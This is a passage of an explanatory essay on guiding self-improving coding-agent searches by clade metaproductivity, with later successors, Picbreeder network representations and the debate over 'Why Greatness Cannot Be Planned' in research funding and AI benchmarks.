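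Biologists call an ancestor together with all its descendants a clade. The clade metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent a is the score that the search can expect from the best agent in a's clade by the time the budget runs out:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)].

Here U is the share of tasks an agent can solve, a′ ranges over a and all its descendants by the end of the search, and E averages over the ways the search might continue after modifying a. The value depends on the rules of the search as well as on the agent, because a search that rarely builds on an agent's children will gain little from them.

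Nobody can know this number in the middle of a search, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from the tests so far. If a and its current descendants have passed S tests and failed F, the estimate is

S / (S + F).

Suppose agents A and B have the following results.

| Agent | Own tests passed | Descendants' tests passed | Whole clade | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 10 of 30 | 16 of 40 | 0.40 |
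| B | 4 of 10 | 21 of 30 | 25 of 40 | 0.625 |

A has the higher score, and if A and B had the same number of children, the Darwin Gödel Machine would be about 2.7 times as likely to pick A as B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is much more likely to pick B.

The choice still involves some chance. For each agent, the system draws a random number from a beta distribution, a curve that shows which success rates are plausible given the tests so far. It then modifies the agent with the highest draw:

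draw(a) ~ Beta(τ(1 + S), τ(1 + F)).

An agent with few tests has a wide curve, so it sometimes gets the highest draw despite a mediocre record. This method is called Thompson sampling. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1 and grows, which narrows the curves, so the search explores less towards the end. With τ at 1, B beats A in about 98% of draws.

The system also decides separately when to create agents and when to test them. It runs one test at a time and chooses which agent to test by a similar draw, based only on that agent's own results. It creates a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents, averaging 14 or 15 tests each.

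Testing the better agents more often brings the estimate closer to the definition, which concerns the best descendant. In a clade with one agent that passes 90% of its tests and nine that pass 20%, running ten tests on each gives an estimate of 27/100, or 0.27. Running 50 tests on the best agent and five on each of the others raises it to 54/95, or about 0.57. That is still far below 0.9, so the estimate can undervalue an ancestor with one excellent descendant and many poor ones.

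### What the theorem shows

Wang and colleagues prove that a search with access to the true CMP could act as a Gödel machine in the original sense, which relies on proofs instead of tests. The proof concerns a simplified version of the problem, with these assumptions:

- Only the performance of the final agent counts.
- An agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when the test takes place or what happened before it.
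- The machine knows exactly how to calculate performance, and searching for proofs costs nothing.
- The budget is finite and known, and each modification uses up one unit of it.

At every step, the simplified machine has a parent and its newest child. It keeps one of them and modifies it, and at the end it returns one of the last two agents. The returned agent therefore belongs to the clade of the agent it kept. The expected final performance after keeping an agent is exactly that agent's CMP, so the best choice is always to keep the agent with the higher CMP.

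This nearly restates the definition, since it assumes that how well each lineage will turn out is already known. It gives a good reason to want the CMP, but it does not limit the error in the estimate S/(S + F), so the support for the practical system comes from experiments.

### How well the estimate predicts success

After each search finished, Wang and colleagues checked how well the clade estimate and an agent's own score each matched the agent's later success, defined as the highest success rate among its descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses the agent's own score, as does SICA (the Self-Improving Coding Agent), which always builds on the best scorer so far.

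This comparison favoured the clade estimate, because the clade's total includes the best descendant's tests. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing the best descendant, then predicted that branch's success from the remaining branches. The table shows the correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship. The weighted figures give more weight to agents whose predictions are based on more tests.

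| Guide | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Clade estimate (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The clade estimate does best in every column, but its lead over SICA on SWE-bench is small without weighting. The figures also seem to come from a separate search tree for each method, so they don't compare the guides on the same agents.

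Some of the advantage may come simply from having more test results. A descendant is a modified copy of its ancestor, so its tests are partly extra tests of the ancestor. An agent that can solve half of all tasks will often score 13 percentage points too high or too low on 15 of them, so A's lead over B in the example could easily be luck. Pooling the clade's tests would reduce this noise even if every agent were equally good at producing successors. But noise probably doesn't explain all of the advantage, because SICA tests each agent on the full set of tasks and its scores were still poor predictors. Retesting agents like A and B on several hundred tasks would help to settle this. If the mismatch is real, A should still score higher than B, while B's descendants score higher than A's.

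Wang and colleagues then compared the final agents after up to 800 tests per method.

| Method | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by two tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench. Its lead on Polyglot also appears to be two tasks, because the percentages all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 59. Differences this small could be due to chance. SICA's SWE-bench result is not a fair comparison, because SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 tests.

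The savings in computing time are much larger but weak evidence for the clade estimate. The Huxley-Gödel Machine creates and tests agents in parallel without waiting for earlier jobs to finish, and Wang and colleagues expected this to save time on its own. A search that chose parents by their own scores could schedule its jobs the same way. In a longer run of 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench tasks, the system improved an agent from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues compared that result with agents designed by people, not with another search method.

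### A new find has no descendants

A new agent's clade contains only itself, so its estimate is its own score. The method therefore can't recognise a stepping stone that has no descendants yet.

Agent B illustrates the problem. Before either agent had children, A had passed 6 of 10 tests and B had passed 4 of 10. In a draw between the two, B would have won about one time in five. Its promise became visible only because the search had already selected it as a parent. A weaker new agent has much worse odds once other clades have a good record. With τ at 1, an agent that has passed 1 of 10 tests would beat B's established clade about once in 650 draws.

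The estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue a line once it has a few descendants. It improves on a rule based only on the ancestor's score, but the search still has to find the first child by some other means.

### Successors in 2026

Later systems have kept the clade estimate, changed the test behind it, or looked for signs of promise that do not require descendants.

#### Better evidence for each change

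*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents but gives them more information. The earlier system shows an agent the record of one failure and prompts it for an improvement. The newer one also lets an agent compare its attempts at two different tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another lineage.

Liu and colleagues' version scored 78.3% on SWE-bench and 93.2% on Polyglot, compared with 73.3% and 77.9% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Both systems started from the same agent, and each had 200 tests and 24 new agents. Removing the comparisons between lineages lowered the Polyglot result to 74.6%, slightly below the older system, which suggests that results vary by at least a few points between runs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their budget allowed few repeats. Still, the gain on Polyglot is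 large, and it came from making better use of the archive's records while keeping the same rule for choosing parents.

#### When the test changes

In their Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026), Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues kept the clade estimate but let the test change. They wanted to improve agents at tasks such as writing research papers, where the judge is another AI system and may become too easy to satisfy. At set points in the search, a new judge replaces the old one if it does better on a fixed collection of examples with known answers.

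After each change of judge, the system erases the old judge's scores and recalculates every clade's record. In a trial that kept the old scores, a new judge barely changed the ranking of the agents. An agent's promise therefore depends on the score used to measure it.

A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers by one of the system's writers and 21.8% of those by a writer evolved under a fixed judge. The two searches used similar resources. One of the four reviewers came from the system, but the other three also accepted more of the system writer's papers. The gains on mathematical proofs were smaller and appeared only in longer searches.

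#### When credit for descendants misleads

*Organon* (2026) describes an AI agent that adjusts a search's selection rules while it runs. On one task, the agent rated each lineage by its own score or its best child's, whichever was higher. It found that a parent with a rating of 1.13× stayed ahead of a candidate with a rating of 2.85× under this rule, and that the rule produced the two worst results in the batch, so it cut the measure's weight to 5%. One task proves little about rating lineages by their descendants in general, but it shows that this kind of credit can keep a search on an old lineage after a better candidate has appeared.

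On another task, the agent gave candidates that had scored zero a small chance of becoming parents because it had concluded that they contained the real designs. The reason a candidate failed can therefore be more informative than its score. A good design with a trivial fault may be worth repairing, and diagnosing the fault can reveal this before the candidate has any descendants.

#### Signs that need no descendants

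*Frontis-MA1* (2026) takes a simpler approach, choosing candidates as parents by their score, how much they improved on their own strongest parent, and how unusual their method is. All three are known once a candidate is scored. However, a candidate that scores below its parent gets no credit for improvement, so its chance of being chosen depends mainly on how unusual its method is. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) applies a learned model to the changes themselves and chooses parents by the rule from *Hyperagents*.

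*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) replaces the clade estimate with a language model that reads the agents' code. The model compares each new agent with up to ten of the strongest in the archive. The search converts the wins and losses into a ranking and can build on a promising new agent before its tests are finished. One comparison costs about 4 cents, while testing an agent on 50 tasks costs about $6.

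Fu and colleagues also criticise the Huxley-Gödel Machine for testing agents on random tasks, since an agent can score well by happening to get easy ones. They instead test every agent on the same fixed set. With one of the same coding models, their system reached 31.1% on the full set of 225 Polyglot tasks in 224 CPU-hours. They compare this with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 30.5% in 347 hours, but no whole number of tasks out of 225 gives 30.5%, so the two accuracies probably come from different sets of tasks.

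When the judge had the complete code, its ranking agreed fairly well with the agents' test accuracy. The correlation was 0.68 across 50 agents, compared with 0.40 when the judge had only the changes. On a different benchmark, the agent the judge ranked highest had solved 18 of 50 tasks during the search, one fewer than the top scorer. Over three evaluations on the full benchmark, the judge's choice averaged 36.7%, while the top scorer averaged 28.1%, slightly below the starting agent.

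These results show that a model can recognise a good agent with little computation, and sometimes better than a short test can. Recognising a good *ancestor* is a different task, because a useful stepping stone may itself be a poor agent. Fu and colleagues trace one case in which the judge ranked a lower-scoring agent first and that agent's child became the best in the search, but they chose the case after seeing the outcome. A better test would compare the judge's ranking with the success of each agent's descendants, as Wang and colleagues did for the clade estimate.

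### Evolvability

Biologists have an older term for this kind of promise, evolvability, which is the capacity of an organism or design to produce useful variation that its descendants can inherit. Two organisms may be equally fit today while one is much more likely to have offspring that adapt to new conditions. Kistemaker and Whiteson's descendant fitness probability expresses the same idea mathematically.

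A mutation's effect depends on how an organism's genes encode its body. Kumar and colleagues note that DNA mostly encodes the two sides of a symmetrical body once and uses the information twice. A mutation that lengthens one arm therefore usually lengthens the other. If each arm had its own instructions, lengthening both would require two matching mutations.

Evolvability can spread even though natural selection has no foresight. Lineages that often produce successful variants leave more descendants, which inherit whatever made their ancestors adaptable. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is designed to favour such lineages. Picbreeder's users favoured them unintentionally, because pictures that kept producing attractive offspring were more rewarding to breed from. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, which found that in Picbreeder networks a person could often vary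 the size of an apple separately from the angle of its stem.

Another possible way to judge a new discovery is by its evolvability, which involves examining how it is built and what small changes do to it. This is difficult for coding agents, but researchers can see the differences directly in small networks that draw pictures.

### Same picture, different network

Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network to copy Picbreeder's Skull. It draws the same picture as the original, so any score based on the picture would rate the two networks equally.

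Each unit inside such a network responds to every point of the picture, so researchers can draw its responses as an image too. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and later layers build on it. In the trained network, symmetry seems to appear only at the final output, after 12 layers of irregular patches. Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder network's arrangement a unified factored representation, because the network stores each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the trained network's arrangement a fractured entangled representation.

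Changing a single weight shows the difference. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes an eye wink, while the rest of the image still looks like a skull. Changing weights in the trained network distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues considered whether they were looking at the trained network's units in an unhelpful way. They also changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the units are viewed. The trained network's picture was still distorted, while the Picbreeder skull varied in sensible ways.

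A smaller example explains why this matters for later improvement. The function |x|, which has the shape of a V, is the sum of two pieces: max(0, x), which covers the right side, and max(0, −x), which covers the left. One network might compute

k × [max(0, x) + max(0, −x)],

and another

a × max(0, x) + b × max(0, −x).

When k, a and b all equal 1, the two networks draw the same V. Changing k alone can flatten the V in the first network. The second network needs matching changes to a and b, and changing only one of them makes the V lopsided. A search that changes one value at a time and accepts only symmetrical improvements could therefore flatten the V in the first network but not in the second.

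#### Does the difference affect later learning?

Kumar and colleagues argued in a position paper that fractured networks would be worse at learning new things, but they did not test this. Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested it in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained networks on one part of a picture as it gradually changed and then changed back, for example as the skull's mouth opened and closed. After each of 30 cycles, they measured the damage to the rest of the picture.

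They applied four such changes to three Picbreeder pictures, and each time the Picbreeder network suffered less damage than networks trained by gradient descent. In a fifth test, which added an X to one side of the skull, every network did badly. The Picbreeder networks were therefore better prepared for only some kinds of change. Even the favourable cases depended on small steps. In a related experiment with the function |x|, a symmetrical network suffered more damage when its training jumped straight to a much flatter V.

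Lehman and Stanley made the four changed pictures by adjusting a weight in the Picbreeder network, which may have made them easy for that network to reach. To address this, they had an image-editing model create two new targets, a different open mouth and a smaller nose. The Picbreeder network again held up better over 120 cycles, but not at first. The trained network began to do worse after 14 to 26 cycles by a measure of what the picture shows, and after 26 to 67 cycles by pixel error. They also report that some of the generated targets worked less well than others.

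Two further tests suggest that the internal organisation caused the difference. Adding spare units to a Picbreeder network left its picture unchanged but made it forget more during later training. Training an ordinary network to copy the Picbreeder network's internal pattern of similarities made it forget significantly less in three of the four tasks. This is good evidence that networks with the same score can differ in their potential for later learning, at least when the networks are small.

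#### Is the objective to blame?

It is less clear that pursuing an objective causes the fractured structure. Woolley and Stanley suggested something similar in 2011, and Kumar and colleagues hinted that open-ended search might be necessary to avoid it. But Kumar and colleagues also said that other forms of gradient descent might do better, and later work supports that caveat.

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) links how well organised a network is to its wiring. Picbreeder's networks have unusually few connections. When Do and colleagues kept that wiring, reset most of the weights and trained towards the target picture, the network became partly well organised. They also made a conventional network more orderly by repeatedly removing units that duplicated others and retraining the rest. This worked best at a particular number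 of layers, which differed from picture to picture.

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) kept both the target and gradient descent, but added a second network that learns to compress the first network's internal activity. The first network is penalised when its activity is hard to compress, which encourages regular patterns. With this penalty, a network trained to draw a Picbreeder butterfly developed a much more orderly internal structure. The method also helped a language-model-style network learn division in modular arithmetic, solving problems it had not seen after about a twelfth as many training steps. Lehman and Stanley, who co-wrote the paper, now think that open-ended search may not be necessary for good internal structure.

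It is also uncertain how far the problem extends beyond small picture networks. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, tend to represent independent factors separately after ordinary training, even when they have room for a more tangled solution. This is evidence against the idea that conventional training always produces fractures, but the experiments used data with a known structure, so they don't show that large models are free of them.

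#### Measuring potential directly

If small changes reveal a network's potential, a search could apply some to each new candidate and use the results to decide whether to keep it. Do and colleagues compute a score of this kind by altering each weight in turn, asking an AI model whether the picture still shows a skull, and counting the share of weights that pass. But a weight that has no effect on the picture also passes, so a network that hardly varies can still score well. A good stepping stone has to produce variants that are coherent and new, and someone still has to judge which of them are worth pursuing.

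People seem to be better than current models at recognising useful stepping stones, at least with pictures. In *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a skull that AI agents evolved without a target varied more smoothly than one trained by gradient descent, though less cleanly than the skull that people bred. The agents often noticed promising accidents, but people were better at following one to a quite different idea. The researchers do not yet know what enables people to do this.

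## Does the argument hold for science and technology?

Picbreeder's users often bred striking pictures from ancestors they had kept for other reasons. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman argue that science, technology and education progress in much the same way, and that society relies too heavily on measuring progress toward ambitious goals. Stanley's talk slides, in *The Picbreeder Experiment*, list natural evolution, technology, culture and Picbreeder together as processes that preserve varied stepping stones, whatever they might lead to.

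### Parts made for another purpose

The book's main historical claim is the hypothesis that "almost no prerequisite to any major invention was invented with that invention in mind." FoAM's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a set of reading notes on the book, includes several of its examples. Engines existed before anyone used one to fly. Microwave ovens came from magnetrons, the tubes that powered radar. The idea of cooking with magnetrons came after the engineer Percy Spencer noticed that one had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket.

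The book's best-known example is the vacuum tube, which controls an electric current passing through a vacuum. kingcnut explains in *Review Essay* (2026) that early tubes detected radio signals by turning a rapidly alternating current into a direct one. ENIAC, the first general-purpose programmable computer, used more than 18,000 tubes. Someone who wanted to build a computer in 1900 would have had no obvious reason to work on radio reception.

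In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 130*, Stanley imagines gathering the cleverest people of 5,000 years ago and telling them to build a computer. They would fail, and they would also stop making the discoveries they would otherwise have made, including those that computers eventually needed.

That is convincing for a goal 5,000 years away, but the history just before the computer is more mixed. Scientific American describes a machine by Lord Kelvin and his brother that could produce a year's tide chart in four hours. They wanted to link many such devices to solve equations with many variables, but could not overcome the mechanical difficulties. People were therefore trying to automate calculation before radio engineers supplied a better part. The show's host, Jim Rutt, adds that Vannevar Bush built analog computers from gears and axles, and that electromechanical relays can do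 the work of a digital computer. Stanley replies that an invention may have many routes to it, but nearly all of them will be counterintuitive.

The hypothesis is also hard to test, because the answer depends on how far back one counts. Suppose every invention has three direct prerequisites, and we count back five levels. That makes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243, or 363 prerequisites. Even if inventors made all 12 in the nearest two levels with the final invention in mind, the other 351, or 97%, could have arisen for unrelated reasons. It would then be true that "almost no prerequisite" was made with the final invention in mind, even though people had planned all of the last two levels.

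### What the book recommends

Stanley and Lehman do not tell people to give up goals. On The Jim Rutt Show, Stanley says that making lunch or upgrading a company's software is a fine objective because it is about one stepping stone away. Curing cancer is different because nobody knows the steps in between. For goals like that, he recommends following whatever an experienced person finds interesting. In SuperDataScience's *SDS 611* (2022), he says this makes people more likely to find something valuable, but they cannot choose in advance what it will be. He also accepts that this approach is risky and suits only people who could manage if they ended up with nothing.

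Stanley and Lehman propose in their book that when funding research, "some of our resources should support the interesting over the objective." Funders usually favour proposals that reviewers agree on, but Stanley and Lehman suggest sometimes rewarding strong disagreement instead. Suppose five reviewers give one proposal scores of 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, and another 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1. The averages are 3.6 and 3.4, so a funder who ranks by average picks the first. Under Stanley and Lehman's approach, some money would go to the second. But reviewers also disagree when one of them has misread a proposal, so a wide spread of scores is only weak evidence of promise. It is also unclear whether "some" means 5% of a funder's budget or 50%.

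Stanley similarly argues that metrics work for modest goals but mislead for ambitious ones. Instead of standardised tests, he would have each teacher review a few colleagues' methods and pass on the promising ones, with a minimum standard to catch outright failure. For AI research, the book describes a hypothetical journal whose reviewers may discuss a paper's idea but not its results.

Hersh (2015), in *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!*, welcomes this work as an empirical justification for letting scientists follow their interests. That goes too far, because the maze and walker experiments he cites did not measure anything about scientists or funding.

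### From algorithms to people

*A Review of “Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned”*, a post on the blog of the software company Atomic Object, criticizes the book for asserting its historical claims without trying to validate them and for relying too much on Picbreeder and evolution. It also objects that someone has to pick out the useful finds from a huge number of useless ones, and that intelligent, motivated people have never worked the way novelty search does.

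The best answer is that the book recommends following one's interests, which Stanley distinguishes from acting at random because a person's sense of what is interesting draws on years of experience. This deals with much of the sifting problem, but it also weakens the support from the robot experiments, since novelty search solved the maze without any such sense. Picbreeder is the closer comparison, but its main evidence is a record of what happened to work.

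#### Planning ahead

People can also plan. *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* asks whether searches for novelty would reliably outcompete agents that pursue stable goals. A commenter objects that Lehman and Stanley's argument concerns search processes that cannot plan far ahead, and adds that an agent with a goal has its own reason to look for novelty, because what it learns may help it later.

A comment on *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* gives the example of A\*, a standard route-finding method. A\* ranks every place it could explore next by the number of steps needed to get there plus an estimate of the distance left. Suppose the goal is 10 units away in a straight line, and a corridor runs 8 units toward it before ending at a wall. Every place along the corridor has a total of 10. One step into a side passage that opens 3 units along, the total is about 11.1, from 4 steps taken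 and 7.1 units left. A\* explores the corridor first, finds the wall and goes back to try the side passage.

The estimate here is the same straight-line distance that led the robots into dead ends in Lehman and Stanley's maze. It does no lasting harm because A\* keeps a list of untried places, which is a kind of archive. The example therefore supports keeping a record of untried options, but not dropping the objective.

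Rutt raised a similar point about a method that marks the junctions it has visited and backs up when it reaches one again. Stanley answered that the maze only stands in for problems whose structure nobody knows. This is a fair reply, since A\* requires a map of which places connect, and nobody has one for a cure for cancer. But researchers are rarely as ignorant as the robots were. They can use theory to rule out some routes as impossible, and they can often work backwards from a goal to the part they lack, as Kelvin could.

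#### Recognising what is already there

A goal can also help someone find a use for an existing discovery. In *Position*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) recount the history of backpropagation, the calculation that tells a neural network how to adjust its connections. Seppo Linnainmaa published its mathematical core in 1970, in a master's thesis on numerical errors that did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos used the technique to train such networks in 1974, while trying to model political forecasting. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised it in machine learning more than ten years later.

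The thesis fits the book's hypothesis very well. But Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the method's relevance and adapting it took considerable work. The people who did that work were trying to solve a problem. Similarly, Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by accident, and Howard Florey's team did much of the work of turning it into a usable drug. In both cases, goals were more useful for developing a stepping stone than for producing it.

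People also share what they find, which speeds up progress but can lead everyone to take the same approach. Lotfi and colleagues cite models of scientific communities in which well-connected groups agree sooner, but less connected groups are more likely to reach the right answer. This partly supports the book's advice to let people work separately instead of seeking consensus.

### The Apollo objection

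The Apollo programme is an obvious counterexample, because the United States set out to put people on the moon and did so. According to History News Network, NASA planned the Gemini flights as a stepping stone to Apollo, although no Gemini spacecraft went more than 800 miles from Earth. The Federation of American Scientists groups Apollo with the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project, and argues that successful projects of this kind have a clear goal and a clear route to it.

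kingcnut offers a reply on the book's behalf. The moon landing still involved significant unknowns, but engineers could break much of the work into problems that they knew how to approach. That was not true in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing people into space from a giant cannon. Stanley himself uses the moon to illustrate false progress: someone who tries to get there by climbing a mountain gets steadily closer until reaching the top. On this account, Apollo succeeded because its goal was close enough when President Kennedy set it.

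"Close enough" may just mean "it worked" unless someone judges the distance before the outcome is known. Specialists could list what a project still lacks and mark the items that nobody knows how to obtain. If the book is right, projects with many such items should usually fail, and projects with few should usually succeed.

The book claims that aiming at a distant goal makes people less likely to reach it. Showing that distant goals fail more often would not be enough to support this, because they should fail more often whether or not they are deceptive. If each unsolved step has an 80% chance of success, a project with five such steps succeeds 33% of the time, and one with ten succeeds 11% of the time. Testing the book's claim would require comparing directed and undirected research with similar resources, and the undirected research might need decades.

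Being close to a goal does not guarantee success either. Jones (2015), in *Success Factors in Human Space Programs*, contrasts Apollo with NASA's Constellation Program, which was meant to return to the moon and continue to Mars but was cancelled. The moon was probably no further out of reach in 2005 than in 1961, since people had already landed there. Jones also argues that the usual explanation for Apollo's success, a presidential announcement followed by broad support and generous funding, is partly wrong.

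### Early results as a guide

There is more direct evidence on the narrower question of whether funders and universities lose good work by judging it too soon. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared life scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long appointments and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on shorter grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. They also produced more papers that attracted little notice, as one would expect if they took more risks.

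This study is probably the best evidence for the book's funding advice, although the institute did not choose its scientists at random. The researchers matched the two groups on their earlier careers, but the institute's judges may have seen promise that publication records do not capture. The institute's scientists also gained freedom and prestige along with more time, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the longer horizon. Nobody asked them to work without goals, so the study supports patience more clearly than it supports dropping objectives.

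Citation records provide similar evidence. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) counted a paper as novel if it cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their first few years, but more likely to be in the long run. A university that judged its staff on recent citations would therefore tend to undervalue novel papers. Citation counts also varied more among novel papers, so novelty alone did not guarantee success.

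Ke and colleagues (2015) looked for "sleeping beauties", papers that went almost unnoticed for a long time before many researchers began citing them. They found no sharp boundary between these papers and ordinary ones. Many of the most extreme cases became important in a field other than their own, which resembles goal switching in MAP-Elites.

Sleeping beauties, papers that go largely uncited for years and then attract many citations, are strong evidence that low early interest does not mean low value. They do not help a funder choose which neglected papers to support, because most neglected papers stay neglected. They also survived without special protection, because journals and libraries already keep a very large archive of science. A paper that gets little attention can still be found there later, whereas a search algorithm that deletes a candidate loses it permanently.

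### Simulated technologies

Computer models can show what happens when inventors have no foresight. Arthur and Polak (2006) started with a simple logic gate and had a program wire components together at random. The program kept a circuit if it met some need on a list, such as adding two numbers, and could then use it as a component in later circuits. It eventually produced complicated circuits that random wiring would almost never have produced in one attempt. These emerged because the program could build on simpler circuits that had met needs of their own, and they did not emerge when the list lacked those simpler needs.

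The result closely matches the Avida experiment, in which EQU evolved only when simpler functions also earned rewards, and is ambiguous in the same way. As the book's argument would lead us to expect, no circuit had to be a deliberate step toward a distant goal. But every circuit the program kept had improved some score, and the experimenters wrote the list of needs.

Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, let the needs change as well. They represent a society's technology as one string of bits and its needs, problems and goals as another. Effectiveness, E, runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the strings match, and the length of each string stands for its complexity. With T for the length of the technology string and S for the length of the needs string, the society's resources are

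R = S × E − T × (1 − E).

If both strings have 20 bits and E is 0.8, the society gains 16 units, loses 4 for technology that doesn't fit, and has 12 left. When the strings are the same length, gains and losses are equal at an E of 0.5. Resources determine how many changes the society can try in the next generation. It starts with a reserve of 100 and collapses if it runs out of resources, including that reserve.

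Each change adds, removes or flips a bit in one of the strings. The society always adopts a change that improves the match. It adopts any other change to its technology with probability 1 − η, and any other change to its needs with probability 1 − λ. High values of η and λ therefore mean strict selection.

| Selection on technology (η) | Selection on needs (λ) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | Every society collapsed |
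| 0.95 | 0.80 | About 11.4% lasted 10,000 generations, the highest share of any setting |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | Most collapsed or stayed simple, with strings of about 11 bits on average, but a few kept growing |

Sustained growth therefore required strong selection and some tolerance for changes that did not help. At the setting with the most survivors, societies adopted 5% of the unhelpful changes to technology and 20% of those to needs. This supports a moderate version of the stepping-stone argument. A society that accepts only improvements tends to settle into a simple, stable state, but if it accepts almost any change, its technology stops fitting its needs.

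About 98% of all runs ended in collapse, but that figure covers the whole range of settings, including many with weak selection, so it is not an estimate of the odds for real societies. The simulated societies also cannot plan, trade or copy one another, and they keep no record of technologies they have abandoned. Unlike fixed-score experiments, Winters and Charbonneau's simulation allows a society to change its goals to suit the technology it already has.

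### Benchmarks in AI research

On The Jim Rutt Show, Stanley calls it ironic that AI researchers, who know from their own algorithms how a search gets stuck, run their field like a simple greedy search. He says a paper has a chance of acceptance if it beats the best published score on a benchmark, a shared test for comparing systems, but an interesting idea that doesn't will probably be rejected.

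Lotfi and colleagues, including Lehman, develop this criticism. They borrow the biological term exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one function becomes important for another. Research ideas can be reused in the same way, but only if they survive long enough. Lotfi and colleagues argue that judging everything by benchmarks imposes an "exaptation tax", because ideas whose value lies in some future use are less likely to survive.

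The main examples come from neural networks. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a network that can retain information over long sequences, in 1997, when the field was moving to other methods that scored better. The paper was slow to gain citations, but LSTMs later powered widely used voice assistants. Neural networks for translation also existed by 1997, but statistical methods dominated until neural ones began to compete in about 2014. A new method had to match rivals that had already benefited from years of tuning and specialised software.

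These cases show that early scores can fail to predict a method's future, but it is less clear how much harm the benchmarks did. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks did not prevent neural translation and eventually confirmed its value. Much of the delay came from a lack of data, training methods and fast hardware. Researchers gained the hardware when they began using graphics processors, which companies had developed for drawing images. More support for neural translation in 2000 might have produced better ideas, or it might have led to ten years of systems that were too slow to use.

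Another of their cases is the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by having one network try to fool another. The paper did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer thought it might not be strong enough for the conference. The conference accepted it anyway, so reviewers evidently looked past the scores. Lotfi and colleagues also chose all these examples in hindsight, from ideas that became famous.

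Attention, the mechanism at the centre of today's language models, came from work on machine translation. Biologists later benefited when AlphaFold2 used related methods to predict the structure of proteins. Lotfi and colleagues credit the translation community's separate standards and problems, but that community had its own benchmarks. It seems to have helped that there were several communities with different tests, which resemble the separate cells in MAP-Elites.

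#### Fields without an agreed score

The case against a single benchmark is stronger where researchers disagree about what to measure. Whether a picture contains a bird is a matter of fact, but people have to decide what counts as a safe or interpretable AI system. Lotfi and colleagues worry that safety research will settle on whichever measures become popular first, before anyone has checked that they track what matters. Critics could answer that safety needs more rigorous measurement. Lotfi and colleagues agree that it needs measures, and object only to making them the main way of choosing research before someone has validated them.

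They propose that conferences rank papers separately by several criteria, such as novelty and benchmark results, and accept the top papers from each list. They would also choose partly at random among papers of nearly equal quality. This would protect some unusual work without anyone having to predict which idea will become as influential as the LSTM.

#### If nothing is ever dropped

Protecting ideas also costs money. Suppose a funder with a fixed budget starts 100 lines of research every year. If it never drops any, 1,000 lines share the budget after ten years, and each gets a tenth of what the first 100 received. If it funds each line for at most five years, the number levels off at 500. Storing a paper costs almost nothing compared with paying people to develop its idea. But the paper may not be enough to preserve a method, which can be difficult to revive once everyone who understood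 it has left the field.

Lotfi and colleagues accept that they cannot tell valuable neglected work from work that deserves to be ignored. They therefore propose supporting neglected work for a limited time, checking what came of it, and requiring it to be excellent by some standard, such as rigour or clarity. They also admit that nobody can observe the discoveries that benchmarks prevented, and compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. They point to evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped widening. This could be a warning sign, but they acknowledge that a field also narrows when it finds something that works.

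Stanley and Lehman now work at Lila Sciences, a company that combines AI with automated laboratories. Lila Sciences' *What’s a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) describes how a colleague, while an intern at another company, kept analysing a batch of synthetic diamonds that looked substandard. Samples that company had discarded as junk turned out to be the ones it needed. Another team member says that a concrete goal helps focus the research and exposes assumptions that hold only in toy problems, so the team mixes short-term work with long-term exploration. The article is a company profile and includes no comparison with an ordinary laboratory.

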